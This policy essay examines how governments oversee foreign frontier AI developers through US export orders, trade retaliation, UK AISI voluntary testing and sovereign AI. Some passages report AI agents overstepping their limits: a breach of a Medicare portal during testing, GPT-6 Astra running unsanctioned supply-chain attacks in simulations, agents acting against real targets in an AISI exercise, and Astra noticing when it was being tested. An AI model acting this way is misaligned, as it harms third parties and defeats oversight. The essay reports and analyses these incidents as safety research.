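The United States therefore met most of the conditions for using a chokepoint to influence a developer's behavior. It could target one company, check the new safeguards and offer to restore access. Anthropic's promise of early access to future models was probably the more lasting gain, since testers may find worse problems than this one before the public can.

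But export law is a poor basis for safety rules. It controls who may receive a technology, so Anthropic could in principle have complied by checking passports and leaving the model unchanged for Americans. Export law also barely addresses accidents during testing. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal without OpenAI exporting anything. In one of Anthropic's badly configured tests, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

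The US government also decides which risks to act on. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Foreigners benefit when those interests include safeguards against cyberattacks, but US oversight would help them less if a model gave bad medical advice only in Norwegian. No foreign regulator can require the Commerce Department to act on its behalf.

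The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. This seems too strong for models that run on the developer's own or rented servers, because Anthropic cut off access to Fable in one evening. The argument is right about open-weight models, which no government can recall once people have downloaded them.

### Allied users and the EU's wait for Mythos

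For most foreign customers, the interruption was short. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Businesses that had already built Fable into their software had the most difficulty, because they had to find every place where a program called the model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised. An order covering a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage.

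The order did not exempt allies, and they had no say in when it would end. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this gave the British government no say in whether the safeguards were good enough. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and urged the EU to depend less on American AI.

The EU was still waiting to test Mythos at the time. Anthropic had announced the model in April and chosen about 40 organisations to use it, none of them from the EU, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). The Commission asked for access for weeks without success, while OpenAI shared its own cybersecurity model, as The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports.

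In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. According to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two sides then had to agree how ENISA would keep the model secure. The American order came about two weeks after the offer, and foreign institutions' access stayed uncertain even after the government eased the order. The Commission announced only on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

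The US government caused only part of this five-month wait. Anthropic's choice of partners kept the EU out for most of April and May, and negotiations over the type and scope of access continued through the summer. OpenAI gave ENISA its GPT-6 Astra model about a week after releasing it in September, so a developer can cooperate quickly when it wants to and its government allows it.

The AI Act may have helped the Commission. IAPP reports that a Commission spokesman said in May that, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed. It is unclear whether this influenced Anthropic. If the company did not supply Mythos to anyone in the EU, the Commission would have struggled to show that the model was on the European market. The Commission had a better argument from July, because Fable 5 was on sale in Europe and uses the same underlying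 model.

By the time ENISA could start testing Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency would not receive. Britain's institute did not get it either. According to ECO, a British government source told the *Financial Times* that national security officials feared this was "a sign of what is to come". A host state gets access only if both the developer and the American government agree, and it needs their agreement again for each new model.

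### Retaliation against foreign regulators

The United States has also tried to protect its technology companies from foreign rules by pressuring the governments that make those rules. Its usual tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, under which the US Trade Representative investigates whether a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. The Representative asks the other government for talks, hears from the public, and can then impose tariffs or restrict that country's services. The process normally takes up to a year.

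President Trump used an emergency law to threaten tariffs more quickly, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the law did not authorise tariffs.

| Foreign rule | American threat | American action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's tax on digital services | In 2019, tariffs on $2.4 billion of French goods | Announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of goods in 2020, but suspended it before it took effect | France kept the tax |
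| Canada's tax on digital services | On 27 June 2025, a new tariff within a week | Broke off trade talks the same day | Canada withdrew the tax two days later and talks resumed |
| Brazilian court orders to social media companies | In July 2025, a 50% tariff, partly over these orders | Imposed the tariff with many exemptions, and revoked judges' visas | The court kept its rulings; the US dropped the extra tariff on coffee, beef and other foods in November |
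| EU competition and platform rules | In September 2025, a Section 301 investigation; in December, fees or limits on European service companies | Had taken neither step by the end of 2025 | The EU fined Google under the Digital Markets Act in 2026 |
| EU rules on online content | In May 2025, visa bans on foreigners accused of censoring Americans | Barred a former EU commissioner and four campaigners in December 2025 | The EU condemned the bans and kept the rules |

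Canada gave in most clearly. American companies were due to make a first payment of about $2 billion under its 3% tax on 30 June 2025, and Canada cancelled the payment the day before. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States, so a broad tariff would have cost it far more than the tax could raise. In return, Canada got only a resumption of talks. Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35% in August, citing other reasons, and broke off talks again in October over a television advertisement.

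The same arithmetic applies to an AI rule. Norland might fine Osprey 40 million euros for refusing a safety test. If Norland exports 4 billion euros of goods to the United States each year, a 10% tariff on them would come to 400 million euros. American importers would pay the duty, but if they made Norland's exporters bear half of it through lower prices, those exporters would lose 200 million euros, five times the fine. Osprey would not have to threaten to leave Norland, because the US government could threaten a tariff that would do more harm.

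A government can also give way before it passes a law. In November 2025 South Korea promised that its rules for digital services, including online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. The promise was part of a wider deal that also reduced American tariffs on Korean cars, so it is hard to say how much the dispute over digital rules mattered.

US threats have had less effect on the EU. In September 2025 the EU fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising, and Trump threatened an investigation the same day. In early December the EU fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content. The US Trade Representative then named European companies, including Mistral, that might face restrictions in America. The EU still fined Google in 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the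 largest online platforms can treat their users and competitors.

Because Mistral is on the list, retaliation could hurt a domestic developer as well as exporters of wine or cars. If the Commission fined OpenAI, the United States could make it harder for Mistral to sell to Americans. Mistral would then have a reason to lobby against enforcing the rules on OpenAI, even though OpenAI is its competitor.

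The visa bans targeted Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had been responsible for the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, and four campaigners from groups that study or oppose online hate and disinformation. One of the campaigners, Imran Ahmed, was a permanent resident of the United States, and an American judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. The bans did not change European law, but a young official at the AI Office who hopes to work or study in America might hesitate to lead a case.

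Public disputes may understate how well such threats work. A regulator that drops a case to avoid trouble with Washington will rarely give that reason, so the known cases probably overrepresent governments that resisted. One sign of this is the EU official's admission that the bloc may hesitate to use the AI Act fully against American firms.

Only about a twentieth of Australia's goods exports normally go to the United States, so it is less exposed to tariffs than Canada. But it relies on American military support, which gives the United States another way to press it. Following the EU's rules closely would probably help here too, because the United States would then have less reason to single Australia out.

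### Limits on the home state's control

Courts can restrain the US government's power over American developers, though slowly. The best example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it bar military contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department.

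Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the first was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and the Pentagon had not shown that Anthropic was an adversary. The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the designation.

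In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and the majority held that hostile intent was not required. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The dissenting judge would have required malice under this law too.

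The designation therefore remained in force even though Anthropic had won half of its case. The company had challenged the appeal ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer that promised a foreign regulator never to allow certain military uses could face a similar designation at home.

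Even so, the Pentagon had not obtained the contract it wanted. Anthropic could do without the department's business because it had many other customers. The export order was much harder to resist because it affected nearly all possible customers for the company's newest models.

Cutting off foreign customers also has drawbacks for the home state. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the June order destroyed trust in American AI and pushed users towards Chinese open-weight models. They note that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised it as available without borders. They also report that Chinese models now account for about 61% of the use of leading models on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to different models, up from less than 2% in late 2024.

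Neither fact is strong evidence of the order's effect. Z.ai could change its advertising overnight, but it must have trained the model earlier, and much of the growth on OpenRouter probably came before June. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they can switch models easily. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was slightly higher than in the previous six months combined. That total does not separate foreign from American customers, but it shows no sign of a broad loss of customers. Governments and large firms may react more slowly, because they have to finish existing contracts and test alternatives.

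The government also needs the companies' cooperation. Rozenshtein points out that officials had a reason to settle quickly, because a long ban on a leading model could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. They also depended on engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI to explain the models and repair the safeguards. Although the Commerce Department could switch Fable off with a letter, it needed Anthropic's staff to build the new classifier.

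## Oversight by agreement: testing institutes and access to models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models, sometimes before release and with safeguards switched off, because the companies allowed it. AISI, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cannot fine a company or stop a release, and the British government cannot order Anthropic or OpenAI to hand over a model.

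### What the agreements provide

AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". It announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A memorandum of this kind records what the two sides intend to do and normally creates no legally enforceable duty, so a company can usually stop cooperating without breaking the law.

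Leading developers agreed at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 that governments should test new models before release, but *Politico* reported the following April that most had not yet let AISI do so. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The institute tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they act against their instructions, and how easily users can bypass their safeguards. In 2026 it also began attacking the monitors that developers use to watch their own agents. That work is more relevant to the cause of the Medicare breach because it examines a company's internal controls as well as its product.

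Both AISI and developers publish results. OpenAI included AISI's early findings on GPT-6 Astra in its safety document on 3 September, the day it released the model, and AISI published a fuller account on 28 September. It is unclear whether a developer can delay AISI's publications or ask AISI to remove material from them.

### Mythos Preview and the two Astra models

Anthropic let AISI test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it had not chosen any organisation in the EU to use the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which requires a model to break into a system to find a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks of this kind. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

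The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. But the network had no active defenders, and the test had no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access to them.

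AISI had deeper access to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks and let the testers read the model's raw reasoning, which can reveal whether it noticed that it was breaking a rule. To find out whether Astra would repeat the summer's break-ins, AISI gave it difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models simulated everything Astra touched, so it could not reach a real system.

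Astra often attacked targets outside the exercise anyway. In 29.2% of its runs it completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Astra misbehaved far less often when its instructions were clearer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports misbehaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The first rate, 12%, is well below AISI's later figure, probably because the two counts cover different scenarios or different behaviour.

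OpenAI says in the same document that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI's test suggests the opposite. Both findings could be correct, since the tests differ. A regulator that relied only on OpenAI's results would still have missed the disagreement.

AISI's results warrant caution for two reasons. Astra frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly concluded that they were. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real settings. AISI also had limited time and did not finish testing whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent.

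In December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The tests used a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had planned to use the test for several months.

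### What Britain can do with a bad result

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published these results. The company told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. AISI could warn OpenAI about what it found, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

Britain used the findings mainly to protect itself. AISI shared them with the prime minister before publication. The National Cyber Security Centre, a branch of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days and to take offline any old systems they could not protect. It also warned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into well-defended organisations.

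This approach needs no authority over OpenAI, and it works fairly well for cyberattacks because the country can repair its own computers. It would be much less useful if AISI found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because nothing like a software update can protect the public. In that case Britain would have to persuade the developer or its home government to act.

Other countries can use AISI's published results for free. In May 2026, a few weeks before the Medicare breach, Australia's AI safety institute agreed with AISI to share research findings and work together on testing methods. The agreement can make Australian testers more skilled, but it does not appear to give them access to OpenAI's models.

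### When the tester causes an accident

Deep access also carries risks. In July 2026 AISI ran a security exercise for AI agents with their cyber safeguards switched off and a live internet connection, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its model was involved in only two of them.

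The instructions had listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. AISI called the agents' behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". It disclosed the incident in August and described changes to its security in October.

A government is in a weaker position to criticise OpenAI for badly isolated tests if its own tests leak too. The incident also gives developers a fair reason to attach conditions to access. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it would recommend security controls to outside testers for higher-risk work. Such conditions are sensible, but a developer could also use them to restrict what testers try.

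### Kimi K3 and published weights

AISI had announced no partnership with a Chinese developer as of October 2026. In July, however, it and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

UK AISI and CAISI almost certainly tested Kimi K3 on somebody else's servers, so their test does not show what regulators can do with an open-weight model. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, but the two institutes published their results on 23 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* explains that the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests. It does not mention any help from Moonshot, and the testers may have used the service as customers.

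Even this limited access produced useful results. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On 41 tasks about browser weaknesses, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights. AISI had said that it would then test Kimi K3 in the same way as two earlier open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had found that those two performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

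| What a tester can do | By agreement | As an ordinary customer | With published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Yes, if the developer offers it | No | Rarely |
| Remove safeguards | Yes, if the developer switches them off | No, though it can look for ways around them | Yes, often by retraining the model |
| Read raw reasoning | Yes, if the developer allows it | Often only a summary | Yes |
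| Learn about training and internal accidents | Only what the developer shares | No | No |
| Keep testing if the developer objects | No | Not for long | Yes |

A regulator that has the weights can also check whether a safeguard still works after further training. In October, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biology models worked, but that retraining might undo the benefit.

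Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Norland could rent that many chips without asking Moonshot or the Chinese government. But by the time Norland found a dangerous ability in the model, anyone else could have downloaded it too.

### Why developers agree, and when they do not

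Developers benefit from AISI's work. In February 2026 its researchers published an automated method for getting around the safeguards of even the best-defended models, and a company would much rather learn of such a weakness from AISI than from a criminal. Government testers with security clearance can also use secret information about what hostile states are attempting. Developers can also tell their customers that a government institute has tested the model.

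Developers may also agree to voluntary testing to make a law seem less necessary. This motive is hard to prove, but giving testers access for a few weeks burdens a developer far less than a statutory power to delay its releases would. Testing still takes staff time and creates a risk that a tester leaks trade secrets, so the time that developers give outside testers varies, from none before release to more than 20 working days.

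In the clearest recent failure of oversight by agreement, AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 by September, although it had tested earlier versions. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld the model by its own choice or under pressure from the American government. Either way, Britain had no legal means of challenging the decision.

Missing a model matters more when capabilities grow quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. The EU's five-month wait for Mythos was slightly longer than one doubling period. An institute that gets access to only every second model, or to each one half a year late, would be advising its government about threats that had already changed.

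### Embedded evaluators

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators from outside. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and follows its models over time, whereas AISI has usually had access to a model for a short period around its release.

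Giving outside evaluators access to a developer's internal testing could fill the largest gap in the present arrangements. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's test logs might have found the Medicare breach sooner, or asked beforehand whether the agent could reach real websites. But the logs cover billions of runs, so a few outsiders would achieve little without the company's monitoring tools and engineers.

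The value of the pledges depends on who employs the evaluators, whether they can see everything, and whether they can report to a foreign government without permission. The companies still control these terms. If Anthropic can dismiss an evaluator who reports a problem to AISI, the evaluator is closer to a consultant than an inspector. In early December it was unclear whether evaluators had started work at either company under these pledges.

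### Whether Britain should make testing compulsory

The British government promised in 2024 to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to do so. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On 30 November the prime minister said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control, according to TRT Haber. Britain still had no frontier AI law, and it was unclear whether the statement would lead to one.

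So far, agreements with developers have given Britain earlier and deeper access to models than the AI Act has given the EU. The AI Office has the legal power to request access, but as far as is known, it has mostly sent written questions. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the office's powers are only months old and AISI had years to hire experts and earn developers' trust. Even so, a British law would have been a poor substitute for that expertise.

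But Britain cannot count on this access continuing. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, and recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees. No British statute can remove this risk, because Anthropic will obey an American export order whatever British law requires. A guarantee from the US government would address the risk, but Britain would depend on that government to honour it.

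A modest law could still help with the developers themselves by requiring any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to let AISI test it before release, on roughly the terms that OpenAI accepted for Astra. Companies that already cooperate would have few extra costs, so they would be unlikely to leave the British market. A company that wanted to stop cooperating would have to give up its British sales or pay a fine.

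Such a law would be easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind, because many of the people who could provide access work in London. It would do little about models kept off the British market, which may include restricted ones such as Mythos 5.1. Companies might also become less open with testers whose findings could lead to a penalty. Parliament could reduce that problem by penalising only refusals of access and leaving companies and AISI to deal with the findings cooperatively, as they do now.

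## Reducing dependence on foreign models and cloud

Britain can test the best American models only while their developers and the US government allow it. Many governments want to avoid this dependence by supporting their own models and data centres, a policy usually called sovereign AI. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) defines it as the development, deployment and control of AI by domestic actors.

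Depending less on foreign suppliers mainly gives a state more control over how its own agencies and companies use AI. It helps the state oversee a foreign developer only indirectly, by making that developer's service easier to give up. A sovereign model would not have protected Medicare, because OpenAI's agent would have attacked the portal whatever models the Australian government used.

Suppose a country, Norland, threatens to block a foreign AI developer, Osprey, for refusing a safety test. Osprey's service is worth €600 million a year to Norland's people and businesses. If a model on domestic servers could replace two-thirds of that value, the block would cost Norland €200 million a year instead of €600 million. Osprey would lose the same revenue either way, but it would have more reason to believe that Norland would act. The EU may already have trouble making such threats believable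 when it enforces the AI Act against American firms.

### Five kinds of control

A state can control one layer of an AI service and still depend on foreign suppliers for another. Most of the costs in the table come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe them as rough orders of magnitude.

| What the state controls | What its regulator can do | What it still cannot control | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
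| Data | Limit who may store, use or export it; audit the systems that process it | The model, which a foreign developer can change or withdraw | Small, mainly for lawyers and officials |
| The place where models run | Inspect the site, demand records, shut the service down | A foreign operator's remote access | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, for government and critical services |
| The cloud operator | Have accounts suspended, or kept open against a foreign government's wishes | The supply of new chips | Estimates for the EU's plan run from €18 billion to €115 billion over ten years |
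| Model weights | Test and alter the model, and keep it running if the developer objects | Later versions, and other people's copies | Often free to download; a few million dollars to adapt, plus the chips |
| Frontier training | Inspect a model before and during training, or stop the work | The supply of new chips, in almost every country | Billions of dollars, rising every year |

Suppose Norland's health ministry uses Claude through an American cloud company's data centre in Norland. Norland controls the data and the site, but an American order could still end the service within hours. Hiring a domestic cloud operator would not solve this, because the operator could offer Claude only with Anthropic's agreement. The ministry can be sure of keeping a model only if it has the weights and somewhere to run them.

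### What most states can afford

Almost no state can afford to train frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and faster since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A state would also need experienced researchers, who are scarce and very well paid.

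Older capabilities quickly become cheaper to reproduce, because better methods halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. If a frontier training run costs $1 billion today, Norland could reproduce that model in two years for about $125 million. By then, with frontier training costs growing 2.4-fold a year, a new frontier run would cost nearly $6 billion. Norland could own a respectable model, but foreign developers would still own the models that most worry its regulator.

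The capacity of Britain's public computing programme grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second) within a year of a government plan in January 2025. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what a frontier training cluster uses. That is enough to run and adapt models for public services, but not enough to compete with OpenAI.

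Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a layered strategy, in which each measure covers for the failure of another.

- Governments should negotiate access guarantees with the producing states, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies.
- They should run models for government and critical services on domestic servers (domestic inference).
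- They should keep copies of open-weight models at home and regularly practise switching to them.
- Small states should pool money for computing capacity that none of them could afford alone.
- Schools, universities and employers should train people who can operate and evaluate AI systems, and give them reasons to stay.
- Organisations should keep up basic cyber resilience, such as fixing known weaknesses and protecting passwords. For a poor country, this almost certainly buys more protection than training a model.

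The investment in people probably helps a regulator most, because someone who can run a large model domestically can also test a foreign one. The guarantees are the least dependable. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves cite the example of satellite navigation. The United States could deny others GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

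One objection to the strategy is that controls on software fail, as American limits on exporting encryption did in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a control can take years to fail, and a country shut out in the meantime still suffers. They also consider whether AI's hacking ability might level off, which would make an older model good enough for defence. AISI's tests of the Astra models, which came after they wrote in August, make such a levelling off look less likely.

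The June order to Anthropic may also have been an aberration, since the US government restored most access within weeks. One counterargument is that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. This seems the safer assumption, because the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

### Mistral as a domestic champion

France, unlike Britain and Australia, is the home state of a large AI developer, Mistral. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Samsung led the investment together with the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). ASML, which had bought 11% of Mistral for €1.3 billion a year earlier, invested another €400 million, according to Nieuws.nl's *Deutsche Telekom investeert 100 miljoen in AI-bedrijf Mistral*. Deutsche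 Telekom followed with €100 million in November.

Mistral also has American investors. Hospodářské noviny's *Evropa si kupuje kontrolu* lists PSG Equity, an existing American shareholder, among the main investors in the September round. Nvidia, Microsoft and several American venture capital firms invested earlier. But at that valuation, all the investors in the €3 billion round together bought at most a seventh of the company, so Samsung's new stake is well below France's 25% threshold for a review. No foreign investor is known to control Mistral.

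Mistral depends more on foreigners as suppliers. It sells its models directly and through Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and it has rented computing power from American companies. In 2025 it announced a data centre south of Paris that would start with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Running its own site reduces its dependence on American cloud companies, but not on American chips.

Mistral's models are also some way behind the leading ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 index in which the top fifty models were all American or Chinese. Mistral may have improved since, but it has far less money to spend. Its September funding round would buy roughly one cluster of 100,000 chips, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000. When Anthropic listed in November, it was worth more than forty times as much as Mistral.

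According to Hospodářské noviny, Mistral has moved from competing with OpenAI towards providing a European platform for sovereign AI. This makes business sense, since a ministry that wants a dependable assistant may not need the best model. It also makes Mistral a useful fallback for France if an American service becomes unavailable.

Mistral does little to help France oversee foreign frontier developers. French officials can question Mistral's engineers and demand its records, but they can't learn from this how OpenAI tests its agents. Having a domestic champion can also make a government less willing to regulate. In late 2023 France, with Germany and Italy, resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, partly to protect companies such as Mistral. The European Commission now supervises Mistral through the AI Office, while a fund the Commission set up owns part of the company.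 This gives the Commission a conflict of interest, though a smaller one than if a private firm, EQT, did not manage the fund.

### The EU's cloud bill

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order to Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a law to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) says that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign companies hold more than 70%. The Commission wants the European share to reach 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

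The bill would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels of independence from foreign control. Each member state would assess which of its activities need more than the lowest level. The requirements in the table come from Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), and the expected shares from Digital-Magazin's *Cloud*.

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned company qualify? | Expected share of public data |
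|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equipment and customer data in the EU | Yes, if no foreign law makes it report unexploited software weaknesses | 70% |
| 2 | Operating staff also in the EU; a cybersecurity certificate; audits of foreign source code | Yes, if it can block foreign access to data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls | 20% |
| 3 | European ownership and control | Only if the Commission recognises its home country | 9% |
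| 4 | European ownership, plus effective control of all software components | No | About 1% |

The exception at level 3 may determine how much the law changes. To be recognised, a country must protect personal data well enough under EU law, keep its market open to European cloud companies, and have no power to make providers degrade or interrupt a service. The United States would struggle to meet the last condition, because US sanctions had already caused the International Criminal Court's prosecutor to lose his Microsoft account. But the Commission would make the decision while the US government was threatening tariffs, so the Commission may be tempted to interpret the condition leniently.

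The bill was still a proposal on 18 November, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). A week earlier, the two members leading Parliament's work on it published a draft report. They warned of "sovereignty washing" and called for common standards and accredited auditors, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They would also require private companies in fields such as energy and health to assess whether their critical activities need level 2 or higher, as techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains. Parliament has not yet adopted these changes.

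Extending the law to private companies would greatly increase its cost. The Commission's highest estimate for its proposal is €18 billion. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that the think tank ECIPE puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years, mostly because companies would have to redesign software built for American clouds. A trade body whose members include Amazon and Google paid for ECIPE's study. Up to €80 billion of the total comes from effects on private companies, and that amount depends largely on how far the EU extends the rules. The remaining €35 billion is still about twice the Commission's figure.

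The bill also aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by limiting permit times to 12 months in special zones. Digital-Magazin notes that the bill does not restrict who may build the new centres, so American companies could build many of them. European officials would then have more sites to inspect, but those companies would still answer to the US government.

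A separate programme would support four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. A call for bids, meant to raise €20 billion of public and private money, opened on 30 July, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The call was still open in November, so the programme has not yet produced any computing capacity. Even five gigafactories together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2 has now. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it.

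None of this gives the AI Office new powers over a model. Having more developers rent computing power from European operators could still help, because those operators have to obey EU orders. But a strict rule would probably lead OpenAI to train its models elsewhere.

### New suppliers in place of old ones

Critics argue that sovereign AI programmes mostly replace one American supplier with another. CNAS, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, found that about 70% of the projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. It concluded that building a national data centre to escape American cloud platforms mostly moves the dependence to another layer. Chip sellers have encouraged sovereign AI programmes, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has urged governments to build their own AI.

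The United Arab Emirates, one of the biggest spenders, fits this description well. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has produced the open-weight Falcon models, but Chavez notes that it trained them on Amazon's cloud with Nvidia chips. An agreement with the United States provides for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a large AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the campus would cost almost $200 billion.

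The first 200 megawatts of the Emirates' computing site were due in 2026, though it is unclear how much is running. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are among the foreign partners. In return for the chips, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The country will have a large computing site on its own territory, which few host states have, but it needs American permission to fill the site with chips and expand it.

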